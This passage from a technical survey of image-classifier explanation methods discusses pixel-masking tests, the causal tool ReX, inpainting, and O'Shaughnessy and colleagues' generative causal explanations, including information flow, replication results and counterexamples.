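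The shape of the mask can also distort pixel-removal tests. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that a network trained on the masks alone, without pixel values, could recover much of the class information. It proposed a revised test, ROAD, to reduce this leak. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting 90% of each bird photograph, neither of which used a classifier. Retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered and 5.3% when they formed one rectangle. Blurring a saliency map makes its mask more block-like, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, so a better score alone does not show that an explanation is better.

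### Actual causality and the ReX tool

The most formal work on pixels starts from the definition of cause in actual causality, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of why a particular event happened, rather than what happens on average. Roughly, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if changing those facts would have removed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values, and if no smaller set would do.

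Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, apply the theory through a tool called ReX. Its causal model of a classifier and an image has just two layers:

- V_i = 1 if pixel i keeps its original value, and 0 if a masking value replaces it
- O = 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked image the same class as the original, and 0 otherwise

Each pixel variable V_i has an arrow to O but none to any other pixel variable, so the pixels are causally independent, and setting some of them never changes the rest. An explanation is a minimal sufficient set of pixels, meaning that it gives O = 1 when all other pixels are masked and no smaller set inside it does the same. This definition uses only sufficiency, but it fits the theory of actual causality. If one starts from the fully masked image, the masking of exactly these pixels is an actual cause of the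 classifier's failure to give the original class.

An image can have several explanations. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if any of three pixels is lit, and all three are. Each pixel alone is then a minimal sufficient set, and so an explanation. If the classifier needed two lit pixels, each of the three pairs would be an explanation instead. ReX ranks pixels by degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel, so each pixel's degree is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

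Exact answers are out of reach for real photographs. Deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it. ReX approximates in the following steps:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles.
2. Keep combinations that preserve the class, and share responsibility among their rectangles.
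3. Cut those rectangles into four again and repeat. If the class needs two rectangles together, keep one intact while dividing the other.
4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts have equal responsibility.
5. Repeat the whole search from 20 random starting cuts and average the results into a ranking of pixels.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, restore pixels in order of rank until the original class returns.

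The final set is sufficient by construction but may not be minimal. Chockler and colleagues also applied the last step to rankings from other tools and compared how much of the image each tool needed. The table gives the average share for ImageNet photographs on three networks, one vision transformer (ViT) and two convolutional networks.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
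| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |

ReX took about 6 seconds per image, compared with about 4 for Grad-CAM, which is not a black-box method. In another test, Chockler and colleagues pasted black patches over photographs without changing their class. About 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations of ResNet50 lay outside the patches, compared with 85% for Grad-CAM and 89% for LIME.

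ReX did not do best in every comparison. One test restores pixels to a masked image in order of rank, and a good ranking should raise the classifier's confidence quickly. On ViT, LIME's ranking did this slightly better than ReX's. ReX also did worse than gradient methods on the reverse test, which deletes pixels in order of rank. Chockler and colleagues argue that this test is misleading, because an image with several separate explanations, such as a starfish photograph that had four, keeps its class until the last one is deleted.

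The size comparison favours ReX simply because ReX searches for small sufficient sets and the other tools were built to do something else. Small sets also have the problem of strange pictures. An explanation that covers 3.3% of an image describes how the classifier responds when the other 96.7% is masking colour.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows that pixels sufficient for a label against a blank background may no longer be sufficient when a few more pixels are restored. ReX found a small set of pixels sufficient for "ladybug" in a photograph that ResNet50 also labels "ladybug". Restoring a few more pixels (the paper gives counts of both 10 and 20) changed the label to "adolescent newt".

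Kelly and Chockler therefore define stronger kinds of explanation. A necessary set is a minimal set whose masking changes the class while the rest of the image is unchanged. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary, and a "1-complete" set also reproduces the classifier's original confidence. In one example, ResNet50 recognised a photograph of a washbasin with confidence 0.6. The sufficient set gave the right class with confidence of only 0.04. The complete set gave 0.757, higher than for the whole photograph, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". Reproducing the original confidence required 82% of the image.

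Averaged over three networks and three collections of images, ReX needed about 4% of an image for sufficiency and about 53% for 1-completeness. LIME and Grad-CAM needed 54% and 59% for 1-completeness, so most of ReX's advantage in size disappears under this stricter definition. The small sets of pixels that are enough to trigger a label leave out much of what determines the classifier's confidence.

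### Editing healthy scans

Masking works poorly when the class means that something is absent. If a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumour", covering parts of the scan cannot locate a tumour, because there is none. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small edit that changes the label to "tumour".

Their method finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumour" and takes the pixel values in its ReX explanation. It then places a small rectangle on the healthy scan and gradually shifts the pixel values inside it towards those, enlarging the rectangle if necessary, until the label changes. With complete explanations, this succeeded on 85% of 560 brain scans within a fairly tight limit on how different the result could look, and on 67% of 277 images of skin lesions within a looser limit.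 Two generative methods, one of them a diffusion model, usually made much larger changes, but they succeeded more often on the skin images once larger changes were allowed.

Kelly and colleagues argue that generative methods explain one black box with another, so nobody can tell whether an edit reflects the classifier or what the generator learned about typical scans. This is a serious point for an auditor, because an edit that changes the label but that no doctor would call a tumour reveals a fault, and a generator that produces only realistic tumours would miss it. However, the tests measured whether the label changed and how close the edited scan stayed to the original. They did not establish that the edit isolates what the classifier normally responds to in real tumours, and Kelly and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the method is useful to clinicians.

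### When pixel independence misleads

Chockler and colleagues argue that the pixels of an image are causally independent. Photographed objects make pixel values correlate, but covering one pixel in a file does not alter its neighbours, and the classifier accepts any array of numbers. For questions about the classifier itself, independence therefore holds exactly. Janzing and colleagues made the same distinction for tabular data, separating true features from the values entered into the model.

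An earlier paper on ReX, *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), says the independence assumption fails for tabular data. But the entries that a program reads from a table are as independent as pixels. The difference is that people reading the result tend to draw conclusions about incomes from a column called "income", whereas few care about pixel 4,096 for its own sake.

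*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) describes a case where dependence between pixels matters. Two pixels both have power, but when the first lights up, it switches the second off. A classifier outputs "active" if either is lit. In the image, the first pixel is on and the second is off. Editing the file to darken the first pixel changes the output to "inactive", so a pixel-level tool correctly identifies the first pixel as the explanation. Cutting the first pixel's power would have let the second light up, and the output would have stayed "active". The two experiments test different things, and only the file edit fits the two-layer model. Chockler and Halpern write that no existing approach seemed to deal with causal structure among pixels.

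A doctor who asks why a scan got the label "tumour" has in mind the second kind of experiment, which would show the same brain without the tumour. In that scan, healthy tissue would fill the space, and tissue that the tumour had pushed aside would be back in place. Many pixels would change together, in a pattern that depends on anatomy. Blacking out the tumour only replaces it with a black region.

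Even purely pixel-based definitions rely on knowledge of this kind. Chockler and Halpern note that tumours are so rare that almost any single pixel would count as a good explanation of "no tumour", since nearly every scan with that pixel value gets that label. They therefore consider only patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and require near-certainty. The explanation must then cover all the likely sites. If the smallest possible tumour size is known, a net of pixels spaced more closely than that would be enough. Querying the classifier cannot reveal where tumours grow or how small they can be, because these are facts about patients.

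### Filling the gap with plausible content

A generative model can supply some of that knowledge. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replace the grey patch with content from an inpainter, a network trained to complete pictures. They look for the region that most changes the output "when replaced by plausible alternative values". If x_R is the region and x_K the rest of the image, the quantity they need is

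E[f(x_K, X_R) | X_K = x_K],

with the inpainter drawing X_R. In the freight-car photograph, Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter completed the car when the patch hid only part of it, and the probability fell less than it had with grey. It fell substantially only when the inpainter took the whole car out of the scene.

This formula is the conditional average from the dispute over Shapley values, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the two matching inputs in Janzing and colleagues' example are pixels, and the classifier uses only the first. If someone removes the first pixel, the inpainter fills it back in from the second. The output does not change, so the first pixel appears not to matter. If someone keeps only the second pixel, the inpainter restores the first, so a pixel that the classifier ignores appears sufficient. A plausible picture therefore does not guarantee a correct explanation, because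 the experimenter also has to know what changed and what stayed the same.

Inpainters have practical limits as well. Agarwal and Nguyen found that their inpainter could replace a bird with background, but when it had to fill in the background around a bird, it added stray feathers and beaks. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a newer diffusion model but still limits it to filling 10% to 50% of the image, in patches, because the model handles scattered single pixels poorly and tends to add a new object when the gap is larger.

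Inpainting also needs a region to erase. It can remove a freight car from the tracks, but many properties that people ask about, such as the age of a face or the thickness of a handwritten stroke, do not occupy a region of their own. Changing one of these means redrawing the whole image while keeping it plausible. A generative model can do this if it produces each image from a few factors that an experimenter can set one at a time.

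## How does a generative model find factors that change the classifier's output?

A variational autoencoder produces images from a few adjustable latent factors, but its ordinary training doesn't use the classifier. Suppose the classifier separates handwritten 3s from 8s. Changing one latent factor might thicken the stroke, tilt the digit and partly close its loops at the same time. If the classifier's output then changed, it would be unclear which of these changes caused it.

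O'Shaughnessy and colleagues run the classifier on the generator's images throughout the generator's training. They divide the latent factors into two groups, α and β. The K factors in α should change the classifier's output, while the L factors in β should account for the other differences between images without changing the output. This doesn't require labelled images, whereas measuring the effect of a named concept does. But the factors come without names, so a person has to find out what each one does by varying it and looking at the images.

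### The causal graph

The method treats the generator and the classifier together as one structural causal model:

- α, β = independent random numbers, each from a bell curve
- X = an image that the decoder g produces from α and β, with some noise
- Y = a class, picked at random with the probabilities that the classifier f gives for X

Arrows run from α and β to X, and from X to Y. Because Y follows the classifier's probabilities, a fall in the probability of "8" from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as an effect, even though "8" is still the most likely class.

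O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give three principles for choosing this graph. It should describe how the data arise and not only which variables correlate, because otherwise an intervention on α would have no meaning. It should contain the classifier's output instead of the true class, so a 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 counts as an 8. And it should have a causal path from X to Y, because the classifier computes its output from the image. An arrow from the class to the image could describe how people write digits, since a writer decides on a digit before writing it, but it would not describe how the classifier works.

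α and β have the same role in the graph, since both affect the image and the image affects the output. Training makes them differ by adjusting the decoder until β changes only aspects of the image that don't affect the output.

### Information flow

Training the decoder requires a measure of how strongly α affects Y. The simplest candidate is the difference between the average outputs at two settings of α, but this can miss a nonlinear effect. If a classifier outputs 1 only for digits of medium thickness, the thinnest and thickest digits both get 0, and comparing them suggests that thickness does not matter. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that the average effect reflects only the linear part of a relationship, and they propose scoring each arrow in a causal graph by the effect of cutting it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues need a different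 measure because α affects Y only through the image, so there is no direct arrow to cut.

They use information flow, which Ay and Polani (2006) introduced in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*. Ay and Polani compare it to tracing the course of a river by adding a dye that does not normally occur in the water and looking for it downstream. Here the "dye" is a random setting of α that is independent of everything else. The formula is that of mutual information with interventions in place of observations:

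I(α → Y) = Σ p(α) Σ p(y | do(α)) log₂ [ p(y | do(α)) / Σ p(α′) p(y | do(α′)) ]

The outer sum runs over the settings of α and the next over the classes y. If α is continuous, integrals replace the outer sum and the sum over α′ in the denominator. For each setting, the formula compares the distribution of outputs under that setting with the average distribution over all settings. If every setting gives the same distribution, each fraction is 1 and each logarithm is 0, so the information flow is 0.

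For the classifier of red and green objects, the information flow from colour to output is 0, although colour and output share 0.53 bits of mutual information. For shape and output, both measures are 1 bit.

Information flow can also exceed mutual information. Ay and Polani describe a network in which one coin toss, W, sets both X and Y, and a further variable, Z, is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 otherwise. X and Y never differ, so Z is always 0 and has no mutual information with W. But if an experimenter holds Y fixed, Z varies with the coin, and the information flow from W to Z is 1 bit.

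### Why information flow equals mutual information here

In the graph of α, β, X and Y, interventions can be removed from the formula in four steps, although they normally make a quantity harder to compute.

1. Suppose someone forces α to a value. The model still draws β from its usual distribution, decodes an image and classifies it, so

   p(y | do(α)) = Σ p(y | x) p(x | α, β) p(β),

   where the sum runs over β and x.

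2. Suppose someone only observes the value of α. Then β has whatever distribution goes with that observation:

   p(y | α) = Σ p(y | x) p(x | α, β) p(β | α)

Since α and β are independent, p(β | α) = p(β). Therefore p(y | α) equals p(y | do(α)) and can replace it.

3. The denominator in the formula becomes Σ p(α′) p(y | α′), which is just p(y). This leaves

   I(α → Y) = Σ p(α) p(y | α) log₂ [ p(y | α) / p(y) ]

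4. The product p(α) p(y | α) is the joint probability p(α, y). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(α) gives

   I(α → Y) = Σ p(α, y) log₂ [ p(α, y) / (p(α) p(y)) ] = I(α; Y)

The published proof replaces the first two steps with a rule from the do-calculus, Pearl's set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) names this rule "action/observation exchange". In its simplest form, it allows replacing do(α) with α if α and Y are independent in the graph after every arrow leaving α is deleted. Here that deletion leaves α unconnected, so the condition holds. In the workshop example, deleting the arrow from colour to image leaves the path from colour through the workshop and shape to the output, so the rule does not apply, and the two measures differ by 0.53 bits. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) adds that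 the three rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of them can remove the interventions from an expression, observational data cannot determine its value.

α and β are independent because whoever runs the model draws them separately, so the equality holds exactly for the images that the decoder produces. The independence is therefore not a finding about handwriting or clothes, and the equality does not establish whether the learned factors correspond to causes of anything outside the model.

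### Factors that act only in combination

Information flow can be 0 even for a factor that changes the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for red round objects and green square ones, and 0 for the rest, and separate coin tosses decide colour and shape. Switching the colour of any object changes the output. But half of the red objects get 1, and so do half of the green ones, so the information flow from colour to output is 0. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues use this pattern, called "exclusive or", to argue that information flow is an unsatisfactory measure of causal strength. The example also contradicts the claim by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues that their measure captures functional dependencies completely.

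One remedy is to hold β fixed while measuring the effect of α. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that in their graph

I(α; Y | β) = I(α; Y) + I(α; β | Y)

Let α be colour and β be shape. The first term on the right is 0. The second term is 1 bit, because the output and the colour together determine the shape, so the total is also 1 bit. They describe this as a variant of their method but do not adopt it, because it favours factors that become dependent once the output is known. Their example is a painting auction, where beauty and historical value both help a painting sell. If a sold painting has no historical value, it is probably beautiful. They see no general reason to expect learned factors to follow that pattern.

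Their main method addresses this differently, by scoring all the α factors jointly. If α contains both colour and shape, the pair determines the output and I(α; Y) is 1 bit, although each factor alone scores 0. The method can therefore find such a pair if α has enough factors to represent both.

### The training objective

Training searches for the decoder that gives the highest value of

I(α; Y) + λ · D

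D measures how closely the distribution of generated images matches that of the real ones. For a variational autoencoder, D is the quantity that ordinary training maximises. λ sets the weight of D.

The causal term splits into two parts:

I(α; Y) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | α)]

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty about a variable. H(Y) is high when the generated images are spread evenly over the classes. H(Y | α) is low when fixing α nearly determines the class, whatever values β takes. If β also influences the output, the class remains uncertain after α is fixed, so this one term both strengthens the effect of α and weakens that of β.

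On its own, the causal term would give high scores to very bad generators. For a classifier of t-shirts, dresses and coats, a decoder that could draw only one picture of each, and picked among them according to α, would get the highest possible score. Another might score well by altering images in ways that never occur in the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare this to telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if they had made a negative number of late payments. The fidelity term D rules out such decoders if λ is large enough, but without the causal term the method would be an ordinary autoencoder.

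Training uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the decoder but leaves the classifier unchanged. The decoder can be trained on the classifier's own training images or any other collection. The explanation covers only what varies in that collection, so a decoder trained only on red objects could not reveal that a classifier depends on colour.

### Estimating the effect by sampling

No simple formula gives I(α; Y) when the decoder and the classifier are neural networks. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimate it afresh at every training step:

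1. Draw a value of α.
2. Draw several values of β, decode an image from each together with that α, run the classifier on the images and average the class probabilities. The result estimates p(y | α).
3. Compute the entropy of this average.
4. Repeat for many values of α, and average the entropies. This estimates E[H(Y | α)].
5. Average the class probabilities over all the images, compute the entropy of that average, and subtract the result of step 4 from it.

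For example, suppose α has only two values, and the average probability of "8" is 0.95 for one and 0.05 for the other. The entropy is about 0.29 bits for each value. Over all the images, the average probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, so the estimate is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

Step 2 needs enough values of β for each value of α. With only one, and a confident classifier, every entropy in step 3 would be close to 0, and a factor with no effect would appear to control the output. For the 3-versus-8 classifier and a clothing classifier, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used 25 values of β for each of 100 values of α. That makes 2,500 images per training step, or 20 million over all 8,000 steps.

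Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured training time in *Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*. Training the explainer for the 3-versus-8 classifier took about 34 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for the same autoencoder without the causal term and 1 minute for the classifier itself. Across three image tasks, the causal term made training 4.7 to 6.4 times as long.

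### A linear classifier

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analyse a case that is simple enough to solve exactly. The data are points in N-dimensional space that follow a standard bell curve in every direction. The classifier has a direction a, and class 1 becomes more likely as a point moves along it:

p(Y = 1 | x) = Φ(a·x)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, so it rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at t = 0. The decoder is linear too:

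X = w_α α + W_β β + ε

The single α factor moves the point in the direction w_α, and the N − 1 factors in β move it along the columns of W_β. The noise ε has variance γ in every direction.

With α fixed, β and the noise still vary, so a·X follows a bell curve with mean α a·w_α and variance |W_βᵀa|² + γ|a|². The average of Φ over a bell curve with mean μ and variance s² is Φ(μ / √(1 + s²)). Therefore

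p(Y = 1 | α) = Φ( α a·w_α / √(1 + |W_βᵀa|² + γ|a|²) )

The numerator measures how far α moves the point along the classifier's direction. The denominator grows with the influence of β, which makes the effect of α harder to distinguish.

The generated points are symmetric about the origin, so H(Y) is 1 bit for every decoder. The causal term is then highest when each value of α brings the probability of class 1 as far from 0.5 as possible. This requires w_α to be parallel to a and every direction in W_β to be perpendicular to a. Fidelity is highest when all the decoder's directions are perpendicular to one another and have length √(1 − γ), because the generated points, including the noise, then have the same spread as the data. A decoder can meet both requirements at once, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that such a decoder gives the highest total for every λ above 0.

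In two dimensions, let |a| = 3 and γ = 0.1. The directions w_α and w_β then each have length √0.9, or about 0.95. The table shows what happens as they rotate together, staying perpendicular.

| Angle between w_α and a | a·w_α | Denominator | Probability of class 1 at α = 1 | I(α; Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.85 | 1.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 45° | 2.01 | 2.44 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 90° | 0 | 3.16 | 0.50 | 0 |

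All three decoders reproduce the data equally well, so an ordinary autoencoder could end up at any of these angles. The two factors together carry about 0.55 bits of information about the output at every angle, but the division between them changes. At 90°, β carries all of it, and at 45°, α and β each carry 0.22 bits when taken alone. The causal term moves the decoder to 0°, where α carries all the information and β carries none.

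### A classifier with two conditions

Causal effect and fidelity do not always agree. Suppose a classifier in two dimensions outputs 1 only for points that lie both to the right of the centre and above it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues write this "and" classifier as

p(Y = 1 | x) = σ(a₁·x) · σ(a₂·x),

where a₁ points right, a₂ points up, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They explain it with two α factors and no β.

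The data fill all four quarters of the plane equally, so with a very steep σ the classifier outputs 1 for a quarter of them. If one factor moves points left and right and the other moves them up and down, the two factors together determine the output. Ignoring the noise, I(α; Y) is then the entropy of an event with probability 1/4, which is 0.81 bits. If both factors instead move points along the diagonal from lower left to upper right, half of the generated points get the output 1, and I(α; Y) rises to 1 bit. The causal term alone therefore favours a decoder that rarely produces points in the upper left or lower right, where half of the data lie.

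The diagonal decoder would also give a misleading explanation. Its points nearly always meet both conditions or neither, so the classifier would seem to respond to a single property. A larger λ prevents this. In simulations, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that the best two directions start together on the diagonal when λ is small and move apart as λ grows. If λ is too large, fidelity outweighs the causal term, and α may control properties that the classifier ignores.

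### Choosing K, L and λ

To balance the two terms, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues look for the largest causal effect that leaves fidelity close to the level of an ordinary autoencoder:

1. Leave out the causal term and add β factors until fidelity stops improving. This gives the total number of factors.
2. Turn one β factor into an α factor, bring back the causal term, and raise λ until fidelity is close to its level in step 1.
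3. Repeat step 2 until I(α; Y) stops rising. Keep the settings from just before it levelled off.

Verhoeven and colleagues found this description vague because it does not define when a quantity has levelled off or is close enough, and the original code did not include the procedure. In their version, they accepted a value of λ if it brought fidelity within 5% of the target, or closer to the target than the next value would. They started λ at 0.001 and multiplied it by about 3.2 each time. For the 3-versus-8 classifier, they got K = 1, L = 9 and λ = 0.001, whereas O'Shaughnessy and colleagues got K = 1, L = 7 and λ = 0.05.

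Verhoeven and colleagues found no significant difference in the resulting explanations. In both versions, a single factor was enough to explain the output, which matters more to a reader than the number of β factors. But a fiftyfold difference in λ means that the procedure depends a good deal on the judgment of the person using it.

### Handwritten digits

The first image tests used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The classifier, a small convolutional network, distinguished 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. With K = 1, L = 7 and λ = 0.05, changing α altered the loops that separate a 3 from an 8 and switched the classifier's output, while the digit's thickness and slant stayed much the same. Changing the β factors altered the thickness and slant but not the output.

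These sweeps serve as a global explanation when they cover many digits. For a local explanation, the encoder computes α and β for a single image. Varying α while holding β fixed shows how that digit, in the same handwriting, would have to change for the classifier to label it differently.

Explaining a classifier of 1s, 4s and 9s needed two α factors, alongside two β factors, with λ = 0.1. Increasing one α factor gradually extended the left branch of a 4 until it completed the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed in place.

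### Clothes

Readers have to judge sweeps largely by eye, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues added two numerical tests, using a classifier that sorts Fashion-MNIST images into t-shirts, dresses and coats. The classifier was 95.2% accurate, and the explainer had K = 2, L = 4 and λ = 0.05.

The first test measured the information flow from each factor to the output, which was large for the α factors and small for the β factors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues published these results as a bar chart without numerical values, but their appendix gives the joint value for the two α factors as 1.03 nats, or 1.49 bits. The maximum for three classes is 1.58 bits, so knowing α leaves at most 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the class. Someone who guessed the class from α alone would therefore be wrong at most 5% of the time.

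The paper concludes that the α factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour. This is true for images the decoder generates, but it is weak evidence about real clothes unless those images cover the real ones well. Even a decoder that could draw only three pictures would score 100%. The result is also not very surprising, because training maximised this same quantity.

The second test is harder to pass because it starts from real images. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues encoded each image in the validation set, replaced one factor with a random value, decoded the result and ran the classifier on it. As a baseline, they also encoded and decoded the images without replacing a factor, because an autoencoder's blur can lower accuracy by itself. Randomising an α factor reduced the classifier's accuracy substantially, but randomising a β factor had a negligible effect. The paper again shows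 these results as bars without numerical values. Because the other factors keep their original values, this test can also detect a factor that matters only in combination with others, which the information flow of single factors would miss.

In the same appendix, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues varied the size of the autoencoder. With only 8 filters in each convolutional layer, changing an α factor still changed the output and changing a β factor did not, but the pictures only weakly resembled the training images. With 64 filters, the factors separated cleanly and the pictures also looked right. A clean separation between α and β is therefore not evidence that the pictures are realistic, so someone using the method has to check both.

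### Comparison with saliency maps

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared their sweeps with the maps from four attribution methods, using the first 3 and the first 8 in the MNIST validation set. The four methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and L2X. DeepSHAP is a fast way to approximate Shapley values for neural networks. L2X, short for "learning to explain", trains a second network to select the few blocks of pixels that carry the most information about the classifier's output.

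The comparison was visual, with no score and no test of what users learned from each explanation. The argument behind it is that the pixels that form the loops of an 8 also show the stroke's thickness and rotation, so a map with one number per pixel cannot show which of these properties the classifier uses. This is correct, and it is a real advantage of changing factors instead of pixels. But looking at two digits cannot establish which method describes the classifier more accurately. A reader might learn much the same from a map that highlighted the gaps on the left of a 3 as from the sweep.

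### Replication and an attempt on text

Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description, because the original code did not work when they began. They reproduced the results for both digit classifiers and the clothes classifier, and extended the two numerical tests to the digits. The separation of factors that change the output from those that do not therefore does not depend on one implementation, at least for small greyscale images and networks of this kind.

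They then tried the method on a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 84% accuracy. The text autoencoder alone took more than five hours to train. When they added the causal term, no version improved its causal effect for more than three passes through the data, and they never obtained a working explainer. Part of the difficulty may be that the decoders in text autoencoders tend to generate plausible sentences without using the code. Verhoeven and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the current implementation would probably work only for small datasets and simple classifiers.

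## Are the learned factors really causes?

In the experiments on digits and clothes, changing an α factor changed the classifier's output. This does not show that the classifier uses everything that visibly changes with α, or that retraining would find the same factors. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020, but in the published reviews, the reviewers doubted that the method needed the theory of causation.

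### The NeurIPS reviews

The most basic objection in the four reviews of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper is that nothing in the causal graph causes α or β, so forcing α to a value does not override anything. One reviewer wrote that this makes interventions and counterfactuals "trivial". Another thought the equality of information flow and mutual information was more an observation than a result. A third would have called the factors "informative" instead of causal, and the fourth insisted that a measure of statistical association can never measure causation.

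That last claim is too strong, since association does measure an effect when the cause is set at random. Training also draws α at random, so the do-operator is trivial here for the same reason as in a randomised experiment. But the experiment only establishes the effect of α, a number that the decoder turns into a picture, and doesn't show which changes in the picture matter to the classifier.

The reviewer who called the interventions trivial also objected that the factors have no names, so a user may still struggle to explain a decision. The same reviewer correctly noted that the proof that β has no effect on the output covers only a linear classifier with normally distributed data. For images, the evidence that β has little effect comes from measurements on particular trained models.

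In the published version, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reply that the causal interpretation is "predicated on our modeling decisions", mainly the decisions to draw α and β independently and to put them at the top of the graph. They do not generally expect the factors to match meaningful features, and they leave making the factors easier to interpret to future work. Two reviewers raised their scores by a point and all four leaned towards acceptance, but the meta-review still recorded a feeling that "causality is not really needed here".

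### A counterexample with two correlated inputs

The proof for the linear classifier also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated. Without that assumption, β can still have no effect on the output, but α changes things that the classifier ignores.

Suppose that two inputs, x1 and x2, each follow a standard bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. The classifier outputs 1 if x1 is above 0 and ignores x2. The decoder is linear and has no noise:

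x1 = a₁α + b₁β

x2 = a₂α + b₂β

For the generated points to match the data exactly, both variances must be 1 and the correlation must be 0.9:

a₁² + b₁² = 1

a₂² + b₂² = 1

a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ = 0.9

The causal term I(α; Y) is highest when α alone determines whether x1 is above 0, which requires b₁ = 0. It then equals 1 bit, the maximum for a classifier with two outputs. The first equation gives a₁ = 1 (or −1, which only reverses the direction of α), the third gives a₂ = 0.9, and the second gives b₂ = √0.19, or about 0.44. So

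w_α = (1, 0.9) and w_β = (0, √0.19)

This decoder maximizes both fidelity and the causal term, so it is the best one for every λ above 0. Yet raising α by 1 raises x1 by 1 and x2 by 0.9. If x1 were the thickness of a pen stroke and x2 its slant, sweeping α would show digits growing thicker and more slanted at nearly the same rate, and a viewer would reasonably conclude that the classifier uses both.

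Another decoder, with w_α = (√0.19, 0) and w_β = (0.9, 1), matches the data just as well, and its α changes only x1. But most of the variation in x1 comes from β, so I(α; Y) falls to about 0.09 bits. The decoder with the misleading sweep therefore scores better on the training objective.

This happens because the method requires independent factors. x1 and x2 are correlated, so they cannot both be factors. If α is x1, then β has to be whatever is left of x2 once the part that x1 predicts has been removed:

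β = (x2 − 0.9 x1) / √0.19

The predictable part of x2 changes with α. Averaged over β, x2 equals 0.9α, which is the average of x2 among data points with x1 = α. This is the conditional average from the dispute over Shapley values, where using it gave credit to a feature that the classifier ignored. Staying within the data distribution can therefore bring correlations in the data back into the explanation.

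The red and green objects have the same problem. Suppose an explainer reproduces them exactly, and α determines the shape. Then 90% of the settings of the other factors must give a red object when α is "round", but only 10% when α is "square". So for at least 80% of the settings, switching α from square to round also changes the object from green to red, although the classifier does not use colour.

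A careful reader could still get the right answer in the two-input example. Sweeping β changes x2 alone, and the output stays the same, so x2 does not affect it. But the reader has to recognise that β controls the same property that also moved with α, which is harder with eight factors and blurry pictures. It also gets harder as the correlation rises, because at a correlation of 0.99 a unit of β moves x2 by only 0.14.

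Changing only x1 during the sweep would hold x2 fixed, but it would bring back the problem of unrealistic pictures. When x1 = 2, nearly all real points have x2 between 0.9 and 2.7, so leaving x2 at −2 would create an input unlike any in the data.

### Rotating the factors

The training objective can also have many equally good solutions. A factor is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions determine it uniquely, or narrow it to a stated set of equivalent answers, such as the same factor with its direction reversed. The objective of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues does not identify individual α factors when there are two or more.

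To see why, treat two α factors as a point on a plane, and rotate the plane by any angle. In symbols, α′ = Rα, where R is the rotation. Then adjust the decoder so that it undoes the rotation before drawing the image:

g′(α′, β) = g(Rᵀα′, β)

Nothing in the objective changes:

- The prior is a round bell curve, which looks the same from every angle, so α′ has the same distribution as α.
- The new decoder draws the same images with the same probabilities, so fidelity is the same.
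- Anyone who knows α′ can work out α, and the reverse, so I(α′; Y) = I(α; Y).

But the sweeps do change. If one α factor of a clothing explainer lengthened the sleeves and the other lengthened the hem, rotating them by 45° would give one factor that lengthened both and another that lengthened one while shortening the other. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) gives a similar example with faces. After a rotation, one coordinate becomes 0.75 times the angle of the head plus 0.25 times skin brightness plus 0.61 times hair length. The code can rebuild the face as well as before, but no coordinate has a simple meaning any longer.

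Rotating α and β into each other, however, can change the causal term, as it did for the linear classifier. Even so, a single α factor does not guarantee a unique sweep. Suppose α controls the loops of a digit and two β factors control its thickness and slant. We can rotate the β factors by an angle that depends on α and have the decoder undo the rotation. For every value of α, the rotated β factors follow the same round bell curve, so they remain independent of α. The images and the mutual information also stay the same. But sweeping α while holding the new β factors fixed now changes the thickness and slant along with the loops.

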